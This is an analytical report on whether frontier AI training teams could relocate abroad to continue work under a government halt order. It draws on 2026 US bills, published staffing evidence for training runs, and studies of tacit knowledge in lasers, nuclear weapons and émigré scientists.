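# Moving frontier AI research staff abroad: visas, willingness and tacit knowledge

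## Why the movement of staff matters when a state orders AI training to stop

If a government orders an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to stop training its most capable models, the developer could obey, go to court, or try to continue in another country. Continuing abroad would take people as well as machines, because someone has to prepare the data, start the training run, and notice and fix problems. Most of the people who have done this at the largest scale work for a few companies. How much an order in one country can achieve depends partly on whether these people could move abroad to continue the work, and how fast.

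### Frontier models and the people who train them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run sets the weights in one continuous job that lasts weeks or months on a large group of chips, called a cluster. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through large bodies of text and other data, predicting at each step what comes next. Software measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the step an enormous number of times. In post-training, developers shape the model's skills and behaviour with worked examples, ratings of its answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. The finished weights are files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the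 model.

Several kinds of specialist work on a training run. Data staff collect, filter and mix the training material. Architecture researchers choose the network's design and size, usually by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to the large one. Other engineers write the chip-level software, which does the arithmetic on each chip and splits a model too big for one chip across thousands. Cluster operators keep the machines going. Parts fail during a long run and a single fault can stall the whole job, so the system regularly saves a copy of the half-trained model that the operators can restart from. Other researchers work on post-training or on evaluation, which tests what a model can do and whether it is dangerous. Without evaluation, the rest of the staff could not tell whether a change had helped.

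In a large company each of these jobs may have its own department, while in a small one the same person may do two or three of them. The number of people a project needs also depends on its goal. Restarting a run that colleagues have already designed takes mainly operators and chip-level engineers, whereas designing a better model than the last one takes people from every specialism. The minimum team, meaning the smallest group able to do a stated task, therefore differs in size for running, repeating and designing a training run.

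### What a halt order would forbid

A halt order is a binding government order to stop training or developing certain AI models. The closest thing to one before the US Congress is a bill introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and model reviews in place. The ban would also cover developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a Reason opinion piece hostile to the bill. One of the six is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors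 have said that today's models can already automate research. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases and described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

The word "person" in that bill matters for staff, because an engineer who resigned and took up the same work for a foreign employer would still be a person developing the system. A second proposal, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced as the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company, after a serious incident, to stop running an AI system, cut off its users or shut it down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The company, not its employees, would be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The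 listed measures deal with finished systems, and none mentions a training run.

A US government order has already affected AI staff directly, though it concerned access to models, not training. On June 12, 2026, the government used export control powers to direct Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The Department of Commerce lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, the German broadcaster DW reported.

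In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to any mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Work that stops in one country can continue in another if foreign rivals carry on or if the halted project itself moves. A project that moved would need chips, files (weights, code and data), money and people. This report is about the people, and it covers the other needs where they determine what those people could do. Access to chips, for example, limits where they could go. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures from the research firm Epoch AI cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). A team that left the United States and would not work in China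 would have to find computing capacity in the remaining 10% or so.

### The argument that staff could move quickly

The claim that a halted project could soon be at work again abroad, as far as its people are concerned, rests on five premises:

1. A small group is enough for the task, whether that is running, repeating or designing a frontier training run.
2. The group's knowledge travels with it, either in its members' heads or in files that they can take along or reach from abroad.
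3. The home state lets the members leave, and a host state admits them and lets them work, within weeks or months.
4. Enough of the right people agree to go.
5. Once abroad, they are beyond the home state's reach.

All five premises must hold for the team to settle in another country and carry on its work there without fear of punishment. Even if each premise were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five held would be only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

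These five are not independent, and the size of the minimum team affects several of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people could do the work and a company employs 1,000 with relevant experience. The project might still go ahead if 95% of them refused, provided the other 50 covered all the specialisms. The host state would then need to issue only 50 work permits. If the necessary know-how were instead spread over several hundred people, the same rate of refusal would end the project. Some staff would probably refuse. Cappelletti reported that a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind were among the employees who publicly backed the Sanders–Casar bill.

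The use of AI in research makes it harder to estimate how many people are needed. Reason recounts that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If models do more of the research, fewer people may be enough. But a team that relies on such models can do less if it has to leave them behind, and the June directive showed that a government can suddenly take them away from staff.

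Remote work relaxes some of the premises. Engineers who stay at home and operate a cluster in another country need neither permission to leave nor a work permit, and it is easier to agree when they don't have to move their families. But the home state can still search, charge and arrest them, so the premise about legal reach is at its weakest. Staff who go abroad and log in to computers in the home country avoid that problem, but the home state can cut the connection. Both arrangements still require enough people with the knowledge and willingness to carry on. A project can survive even partly within the home state's reach if its members think prosecution is unlikely or accept the risk.

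### Two arguments from 2026 about leaving the United States

Early in 2026, a dispute unrelated to a halt order led people to discuss whether a frontier developer might move abroad. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from business with the Pentagon and with other defence contractors. Some Europeans began to discuss bringing Anthropic to Europe. A commentator whom DW interviewed doubted that the company could "pack their cases and jump on a plane", and instead favoured creating a new European laboratory with Anthropic's help, so that European researchers would not leave for American firms.

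In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anders Woodruff argues that the American executive could probably stop such a company from leaving. To escape the government's leverage, the company would have to stop renting American data centres and move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad. Under the Export Administration Regulations, taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it. In response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest. The executive can use these powers without a vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison. Secrecy would not help much either. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at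 a time, but a frontier developer would have to move millions, and the departure of hundreds or thousands of staff would make the news immediately.

Woodruff also considers a desperate version, "cut losses and escape", in which people leave with their private money and abandon everything else. He accepts that the measures he lists would probably not stop them, but he thinks they would still fail as a company. Washington could press chip makers, which depend on American equipment and software, not to supply the company. Any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to turn it away, which would make even salaries hard to pay. Without the files, the company would have only what its staff remembered, which he thinks is probably too little to compete with the companies that stayed. Replying to a reader, he said more explicitly that American staff can probably move abroad,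 including to foreign employers, but argued that they cannot take enough chips, money and intellectual property with them to keep the company's lead. He added that politicians would find it easier to act on a clear mass exodus than on the present trickle of people to the French developer Mistral.

The June directive supports the argument about state power: the government used existing export controls, and the company complied the same day. The argument about memory is weaker. Redwood Research gives it a single sentence, with no evidence of how much of a laboratory's know-how its staff carry in their heads. Woodruff also asks whether the emigrants could compete with American companies that are still training, but a halt order that bound every American developer would stop those companies too. A team abroad could then make progress while they could not, even if it was slow and much weaker than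 before, though the order would not stop rivals in China.

Anton Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, reaches a similar verdict on a sudden move by looking at what the company needs. He thinks a frontier developer is closer to a thin wrapper around its computing power than to the software firm that enthusiasts picture, a group of clever engineers who might come to prefer Paris to San Francisco. When he wrote, about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were coming online for Anthropic in a single project, while the whole of EuroHPC, Europe's public supercomputing network, had roughly 57,000 AI chips. The gap is about seventeenfold, though the comparison is rough because chips differ in power. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would not operate before 2028. Moving would also have delayed Anthropic's efforts to raise capital. It was preparing to sell shares to the public,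 hoped to do so before OpenAI, and would have had to start that process again on a smaller exchange. Since the company believed that the next few years would be decisive, Leicht thought it very unlikely to accept such a delay.

That reasoning also assumes that the company can keep training if it stays. Under a halt order, staying would mean no frontier training, so a late start abroad on fewer chips might look better than none. But the shortage of chips would still limit what engineers could do on arrival, however many were willing to move.

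Redwood Research and Leicht disagree about gradual movement. Redwood Research expects that even a slow transfer of employees and data centres would provoke a substantial backlash from the government. Leicht recommends that allied governments encourage something close to such a transfer. Under this proposal, a coalition, perhaps beginning with Canada and European states, would ask developers what would persuade them to expand abroad. It could offer government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and copyright rules at least as permissive for training as America's. The aim is for allied democracies to host a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business, partly as a backup in case the United States overreaches. Leicht wants this done in close communication with Washington, which could still set some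 limits on technology transfer.

When a lab expands abroad gradually, some staff already live and work in the host state when a halt order arrives, so they have no border to cross. Anthropic had such staff by February 2025, when Euronews (2025) reported that its Zurich team was developing multimodal capabilities, such as handling images as well as text, for Claude's training. But the terms of the US government's June 2026 directive still covered every foreign national on Anthropic's staff in Switzerland.

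## How few people can train a frontier model

About five people kept one of Google's training runs going for 40 days, while OpenAI needed hundreds to produce GPT-4.5. Both figures come from insiders, and they are compatible because they describe different tasks. "Minimum team" can refer to at least four tasks, each with its own starting point:

| Task | What the team already has | Rough number of people |
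|---|---|---|
| Keep a running job alive | A finished design, prepared data, tested software and a working cluster | About 5 |
| Repeat a known run | Suitable tools, and knowledge of which choices worked | 5 to 15 |
| Train a model better than any before | Tools from the last model, some of which will fail at the new scale | Dozens to hundreds |
| Sustain a research programme | One successful model, which the next has to beat | Hundreds, perhaps thousands |

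The estimates of how many people it takes to build a better model or run a whole programme are the least certain. So the case for a quick move abroad is strongest for a team that only wants to finish or repeat a training run.

### Keeping a run going

The figure of five comes from Vlad Feinberg, a pretraining lead at Google DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*, an interview on The Peterman Pod podcast, he described the training of Gemini Flash 2.0, which Google released around the end of 2024. "We probably had five people on the rotation," he said. They handed over to one another day by day and split the shifts between Paris and Mountain View, California, to cover the nights, but nobody slept much. If the software that feeds data to the chips slowed down or hit a gap in the data, someone had to fix it quickly because chip time was being wasted.

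Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A crew of five is close to that minimum, so its size may reflect the need for constant cover as much as the amount of work.

The figure excludes everyone whose work came before the run. Flash 2.0 was the first of Google's fast, cheap Flash models to use a "mixture of experts", a network with many parts, only a few of which process each piece of text. Engineers first had to establish that such a model could answer quickly enough. A member of Feinberg's team came up with the method that made this possible while working with a colleague and several people from Google's team in Israel. Feinberg's group also works on distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one. Its distillation software has gone through three or four generations, and one rewrite took around four months. Flash 2.0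 was the largest model Google had trained in the Flash series, but not its largest overall.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually detailed record of what goes wrong in a large training run. It covers 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 chips, during which the job stopped 466 times, or almost nine times a day. Only 47 stops were planned, for maintenance or changes to the settings or data. Faulty chips caused 148 of the other 419, faults in the chips' memory caused 72, software bugs caused 54, and network switches or cables caused 35.

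Yet the staff had to make significant manual interventions only three times in those 54 days. Software handled the other stops, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The engineers could concentrate on problems the software did not solve, such as finding chips that still worked but ran slowly, since a single one can hold up thousands of others. They also adjusted the mix of training data during the run, for example by adding more mathematics and non-English text.

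Other teams had less automation at the time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand because the common training software could not recover by itself. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Salamandra, a family of much smaller models, also had to submit a new job after every error, although a standard feature of the scheduling software could have queued the next job automatically. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, later kept a job on 9,600 chips doing useful work 97% of the time for three months. The number of people on watch evidently depends at least as much on the team's software as on the size of the model. A team that left its recovery tools behind would need more operators or lose more time.

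The operators are also hard to replace. Feinberg said that his researchers both design the model and look after the run, and that the two roles cannot be separated. The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fit that description. They list 24 people under "training run babysitting" for GPT-4's pretraining, including 15 of the 18 core contributors to pretraining. These core contributors led areas such as data, optimisation and hardware, and OpenAI could not have expected the same result from a rota of junior technicians.

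### Repeating a known run

In April 2025 OpenAI published a recorded conversation about GPT-4.5 between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the people who built the model. One of them, Alex Paino, estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4. Paino was well placed to judge because he is listed in the GPT-4 credits as vice lead for architecture and data.

The estimate assumes a group working at OpenAI in 2025, with the systems and knowledge the company had built up in the two years since GPT-4. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the recording, attributes the easier retraining to past experience and better systems. Paino's group would also have had OpenAI's data and a cluster that other people kept in working order. Five to ten people who had left without these resources would have faced a harder task. GPT-4 was also no longer a frontier model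 by 2025, so retraining it would not have returned a team to the frontier.

The American company Arcee AI is a better guide to what a small group can do without a frontier developer's private files. Its largest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them at a time. In Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, Arcee's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told the researcher Nathan Lambert that 13 people at the company worked on the model every day. The whole company had 30 staff. According to VentureBeat, Arcee committed $20 million, nearly half the money it had raised, to a single 33-day training run on 2,048 chips.

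Arcee saved labour by building on other developers' work. The team started from TorchTitan, an open-source training program, and modified it heavily. It adapted a technique from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for spreading work evenly among the parts of the network. It chose a newer training algorithm, Muon, partly because it had already worked at scale for another Chinese model, Kimi. The company Datology helped prepare the data, and Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, the description published with a later version of the model, names Prime Intellect as the computing partner. The team had also trained two smaller models first, for about 30 and 45 days. Even so, the first ten days of the large run were unstable, and parts of the network repeatedly stopped working properly before the team got the run under control.

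When Arcee began in 2023, it only adapted other companies' models. It seems to have decided on Trinity Large around July 2025, aiming to release it the following January. A team abroad with the chips and the money could therefore use public tools and outside help to produce a large, useful model within about half a year. Such a model would still fall well short of the frontier. Arcee's cluster had an eighth as many chips as Meta's had for Llama 3 in 2024, though Arcee's chips were roughly twice as fast. Atkins also said Arcee's reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from trial and error, needed much more work.

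Lambert worked on Tülu 3, a post-training project at the research institute Ai2 that ran from mid-July to November 2024 and had more than 20 authors. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, he estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach elsewhere, though this covers only post-training. The original team had to discover what worked and evaluated about 1,000 versions of its models in the process. His rule of thumb is that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

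### Training a better model, and then another

The OpenAI recording suggests a gap larger than tenfold between the number of people needed to train a new model and the number needed to repeat an old one. Altman said that GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort. Business Insider reported this remark as being about GPT-4, but Deciphr AI quotes him as speaking of GPT-4.5, which makes more sense given Paino's estimate that repeating GPT-4 would take five to ten people. If "hundreds" means at least 200, GPT-4.5 took at least 20 times as many people as Paino thought necessary to repeat GPT-4.

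Much of the difference comes from work before the run. Feinberg explained that each record-sized run uses more computing power than any before it, so the developers cannot rehearse it at full size. They test ideas on small models and try to predict from the results how a large one will perform. Many ideas fail, and some that work on a small model stop working on a larger one. OpenAI began planning GPT-4.5 about two years before its release and spent about a year on preparation, including several large trial runs, before the main run. For the last six to nine months of that period, the people designing the model and those designing the computer systems worked on a joint plan. No single cluster was big enough, so they had to make the training work across several.

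Despite the preparation, staff started the run with unresolved problems and worked on them as it continued. Several faults that seemed unrelated turned out to have one cause, a rare bug in a simple addition function in PyTorch, the open-source software that much AI research depends on. The team had thought this the least likely explanation. Diagnosing such faults depends partly on unwritten skill, but it also takes enough people to investigate several possible causes at once during the run.

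OpenAI used the staff it had, so its project doesn't show that hundreds of people were necessary. Lambert found from private conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories that core language modelling teams stay small even as the companies grow. The few people who make the final choices about design and data need to work closely together, and adding more of them makes the decisions worse. Work such as acquiring data and writing tests is easy to divide among larger teams. This suggests that a project could manage with several dozen people if it bought data and gave up products and extra features. GPT-4 supports that guess, because its credits name 68 different people under pretraining and it was among the best models in the world when it came out. But that was in 2023, and the 68 do not include everyone who worked on post-training, image input or evaluation.

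A research programme needs several such groups at once. While one looks after the current run, others build tools for the next model and test ideas that may take years to produce results. Lambert advises laboratories to keep long-term researchers apart from the modelling team, because otherwise urgent work will always displace theirs. A team that had moved abroad could neglect long-term work for one model, but if it did so for several, it would run out of improvements to make.

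### What the credit lists count

For most models, published credit lists are the only detailed evidence of staffing, but companies compile them to share out credit. The lists for Llama 3 are among the more useful because Meta stated its rule for classifying contributors. Core contributors worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration, and ordinary contributors for at least one-fifth. There are about 236 core contributors and 323 ordinary ones. If everyone worked full time while they were on the project, it had an average of roughly 220 to 450 people at any one time. That total covers far more than pretraining, including safety work and experiments with images and speech.

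Many contributor lists overstate how many people the training needed. In the GPT-4 credits, some names recur under four or five headings, so adding up the headings counts those people several times. The list also includes people who worked on product design, usage policy and the launch. Llama 3's contributor list prints two names twice. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed et al., 2026) lists more than 80 names before the letter H, without describing what each person did. The list includes Feinberg and also Demis Hassabis, the head of the whole laboratory. Paino recalled that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took "a much smaller number of people" than GPT-4.5, yet *GPT-4o System Card* (Hurst, Lerer et al., 2024) credits more than 70 core contributors, besides separate leads for audio and vision.

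The same lists also leave people out. Someone who gave a tenth of their time to Llama 3 would not qualify as a contributor, and Meta thanks well over 100 others in the acknowledgements. The citation in Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Preview* lists 23 individual authors and three whole teams, from Arcee, Datology and Prime Intellect. Credit lists rarely include data-centre technicians or the outside programmers who wrote the open-source software. Meta also relied on human annotators to compare and edit Llama 3's answers, and a team repeating its post-training would have to hire annotators or use a model instead.

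The GPT-4 credits can't show what would have happened if one of the people listed had been absent. For most tasks it may have made very little difference, but a few tasks have only one name beside them. For example, Phil Tillet is the only person listed under the chip-level code for long texts. He is also listed as the lead for Triton, the programming language in which OpenAI wrote much of its chip-level software. Colleagues may well have been able to take over, but a team of 50 general engineers with nobody who could do that job could be worse off than a team of ten that covered every specialism.

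### Who has to be at the data centre

Most of the people in these figures can work far from the chips, because engineers can start a job, read its measurements, change its code and restart it over a network connection. Feinberg's crew ran the same job from two offices about 9,000 kilometres apart, so at least one office was far from the machines. OpenAI's use of several clusters for GPT-4.5 also suggests remote work, because its engineers could not have sat beside all of them.

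A training run still needs technicians on site. Recovery software can move a job away from a broken chip, but someone eventually has to replace it, and Meta's log records frequent failures of chips, memory, switches and cables. The technician needs to understand the hardware but can know almost nothing about the model. Such staff often work for the data centre's operator, so a developer that rents computing power abroad can use the people already there. During Arcee's run, for instance, the data centre's operator took the machines offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Few members of the minimum team therefore have to cross a border to do their jobs. They would more often move to get out of their home state's legal reach or because they work better together.

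Lambert thinks remote work can harm a small modelling team while methods are changing fast, because people in one room learn quickly from one another's results. This applies mainly to designing a new model. An operator watching a settled run has less need to be in the same room as colleagues, and Lambert calls babysitting the chips "largely an idle activity".

Engineers are less likely to have idle hours on a new cluster. OpenAI's staff said that a new generation of hardware fails often at first and much less once engineers understand it. The Salamandra team also said that its brand-new cluster made the work harder. A project that had just moved abroad would probably start with unfamiliar machines, new network equipment and new technicians, at the stage when it most needs hardware specialists. GPT-4's credits list ten people for scaling up the computing cluster and eight for checking that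 the hardware computed correctly. A crew of five might be enough later, but starting with so few would be risky.

### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. Agents can take over some of the work in all four tasks, but they would shrink some teams by a larger proportion than others.

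Automation would save the fewest people in the crew that keeps a training job running. By 2024, ordinary software already handled nearly all restarts at Meta, and Feinberg described keeping a job running as very interactive "at the time". An agent that read the measurements at night and repaired simple faults could replace a shift, and might cut a crew of five to two or three people on call. They would still need to know enough to recognise when the agent was wrong, since a mistaken change could waste days of computing.

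Agents help most with repeating a run when the team has lost its tools. Paino's five to ten people would have had OpenAI's software, but a group that had left its files behind would have to write or adapt a lot of code, as Arcee did with 13 people and public programs. Current agents are best at tasks like writing software to a known specification, so they could narrow the difference between a team that brought its code and one that did not. They would help less with facts that the team doesn't know and that aren't public, such as which mixture of data had worked.

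A better model requires new ideas and many experiments, and the 2026 evidence on this work is about speed. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, but that does not mean half the staff could now do the same job. The saving may be larger if, as Lambert argues, extra people add less and less to a modelling team, because doubling a laboratory's pace by hiring would then take more than twice the staff. But he also regards computing power as the main bottleneck in such projects. Agents can propose experiments faster than a small cluster can run them, and running the agents also takes chips. A team abroad with plenty of agents and few chips would probably gain much less than Anthropic did.

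The number of people a laboratory needs to keep its position depends on how fast its rivals improve their models. If every developer doubles its pace, the laboratory needs as many people as before. If a halt order bound most of its rivals, a small group using AI agents would only have to improve on its own last model.

Feinberg doubts that AI will replace all the roles in a laboratory, mainly because somebody has to be accountable for how an organisation uses its money and computing power. A company cannot pass the blame for a bad decision to a model. This is a good reason to expect people to remain in charge, but a handful of them could make the decisions for a very large number of agents. Such a small team would depend heavily on its agents, and the June directive showed that the US government could cut off access to them. A team with its own copy of a model's weights could keep its agents,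 but it would have to run them on chips that it also needed for training.

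## What tacit knowledge is and how it passes between people

A team small enough to move abroad still has to bring its know-how. Some of that is in files, which staff can copy quickly if nobody stops them. The rest is in people's heads and habits, and they could not write all of it down even if they tried. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi called this part tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) quotes him: "An art which cannot be specified in detail cannot be transmitted by prescription." An apprentice learns it by watching and imitating a master, and picks up rules that the master himself could not state.

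Riding a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge. The Edinburgh social scientists MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that most people can ride but few can say how they do it, and that nobody teaches a child with a long list of instructions.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unspoken.

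Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, because they hold it back, assume the other person already has it, or don't realise that it matters. A cook who gives a friend a recipe may not mention that the butter should be soft, because in her kitchen it always is.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like a cyclist's balance. A physicist can describe the forces involved, but nobody can apply the description fast enough to stay upright.

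Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it only by living in that society. Cyclists in traffic, for example, need to understand what a driver's glance or wave means, and these meanings differ between cities and change over time. In a review of the book, Taber explains that Collins sees individuals as parasites on knowledge that society holds.

### Undocumented, secret and distributed knowledge

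Tacit knowledge is easy to confuse with undocumented, secret or distributed knowledge. Undocumented knowledge is know-how that someone could write down but hasn't, such as which switch restarts the boiler after a power cut. Secret knowledge may be written down clearly, like a restaurant's sauce recipe in a locked drawer. Distributed knowledge is spread across a group so that no member has all of it, as in a school play where the actors, the prompter and the lighting operator each know their own part.

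Many writers don't clearly separate tacit knowledge from knowledge that simply hasn't been written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, reprinted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, covers both, because it includes anything that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A practical test is to have the holder write down everything he can and give the result to a competent newcomer. If the newcomer can then do the work, the knowledge was only undocumented or secret. If he can't, some of it was probably tacit.

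The distinction affects what a departing team can take with it:

| Kind of knowledge | Files | One person | A whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented | Only after someone writes it down | That person's share | Yes |
| Secret | Yes, if recorded | Whatever that person had access to | Yes |
| Distributed | The written parts | One part | Yes, if it covers every specialism |
| Relational tacit | Some, where habits are built into code | Much of it, within one specialism | Yes |
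| Somatic tacit | No | That person's own skill | Yes |
| Collective tacit | No | Yes, but it goes out of date | The team's own customs, but not those of the society it left |

Somatic skill probably matters little in AI work, most of which happens at a keyboard. Relational and distributed knowledge are more likely to be obstacles, and both were present in the laboratories Collins visited.

### Copying a laser and measuring a crystal

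In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet in *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported meeting nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories learned through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Four of the twelve links Collins traced involved somebody moving to another laboratory for a long period. A go-between who had never built the laser was no help, even one who "had all the particulars".

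Visitors often missed important details because their hosts were unaware of them too. In Physics Today's *Q&A* with him, Collins described a builder working from a circuit diagram, who would naturally put a heavy component on the bench, making the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working model would build a frame to hold the component close. Written detail could also mislead. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, concluded that they had to be machined very precisely, and could not do it. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked.

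Some of these difficulties came from secrecy. The universities were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins acknowledged that a new experimental technique was probably an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge, so the seven laboratories don't show how common the problem is.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes a later case, studied partly by watching the work, in which secrecy was less of an obstacle. Physicists wanted to make mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors from sapphire because a sapphire crystal vibrates for a very long time after being struck, a property expressed as its quality factor, or Q. For about 20 years a Moscow group had reported Qs of up to 400 million, while no Western laboratory had got above about 50 million. In 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent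 a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group tried 20 different set-ups on a crystal the Moscow physicist had left behind, then learned from him that it was a poor one. In June 1999, after another week of working with him, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

Much of what he taught them was mundane. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, and greased the thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear. He also accepted a poorer vacuum in trial runs, which halved the pumping time. Above all he was patient, adjusting the set-up for days before he believed a result that the Glasgow group would have accepted after a morning. The Moscow group had published a book that mentioned grease and showed a short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a rough diagram.

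Almost all of this was what Collins later called relational knowledge. He saw no sign that the two groups lacked a common scientific culture. Once Glasgow had learned this single technique, it was easy to move. One trained member of the group was enough to repeat the measurement at Stanford, on an American crystal and without a Russian present.

### Weapons programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapon designers and compared the histories of national programmes, in a study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Their interviewees said that a newcomer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put all the knowledge into a classified textbook, but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Although designing a nuclear weapon took a large organisation, the United States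 had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s by one estimate, and 70 by another.

The first designers of the atomic bomb badly underestimated the work involved. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the laboratory at Los Alamos had room for 43 people. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had not foreseen.

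Soviet intelligence obtained a detailed description of an American atomic bomb design from the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain's experience is closer to that of an emigrating team, because more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but helped to compile a manual from memory. Britain still took five years. Its scientists had not been involved in every part of the American work, and they could describe some components without knowing how to make them. By 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on the British bomb, not counting industrial workers.

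These durations are a poor measure of tacit knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Each country also had to produce nuclear material, and the countries differed in resources and urgency. The designers also had a motive to stress human judgement, since it was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. However, the minority of them who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered.

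Research on biological weapons programmes points to similar organisational problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) had argued in an earlier article of the same name that intangible factors constrained small programmes as well as large ones, and that secrecy made covert programmes harder still by restricting the spread of knowledge. An AI team hiding from its home state might have the same trouble if its members could not talk freely. According to George Mason University (2024), her employer, new technologies such as AI do not remove the barrier because using them takes new expertise. That judgement predates the AI agents of 2026, which can do more of the work themselves.

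### What displaced scientists took with them

Historical cases can't separate the effect of losing people from everything else that happened, so economists have tried to measure it using events that removed scientists for reasons unrelated to their research. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" scientists. Some university departments lost more than 60% of their staff, while others lost nobody. Allied bombing later destroyed some departments' buildings but not others.

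Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of losing scientists with those of losing facilities to bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied) in the short run, four times the effect of losing 10% of its facilities (0.05). The data, which Waldinger (2012) described in an earlier version of the paper, cover German and Austrian departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Losing a scientist in the top 5% reduced long-run output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for losing any scientist.

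These figures reflect the loss of much more than tacit knowledge. The dismissed scientists also took their talent and reputation with them, and Waldinger attributes much of the lasting damage to weaker hiring afterwards.

In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger estimated the gain to the United States by comparing patenting in the research fields of émigré chemists with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the émigrés attracted new researchers. Inventors already in those fields did not become more productive. Building up a field in this way takes years, so the result is only weak evidence of whether a team could resume a project within months.

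### Whether written records can be enough

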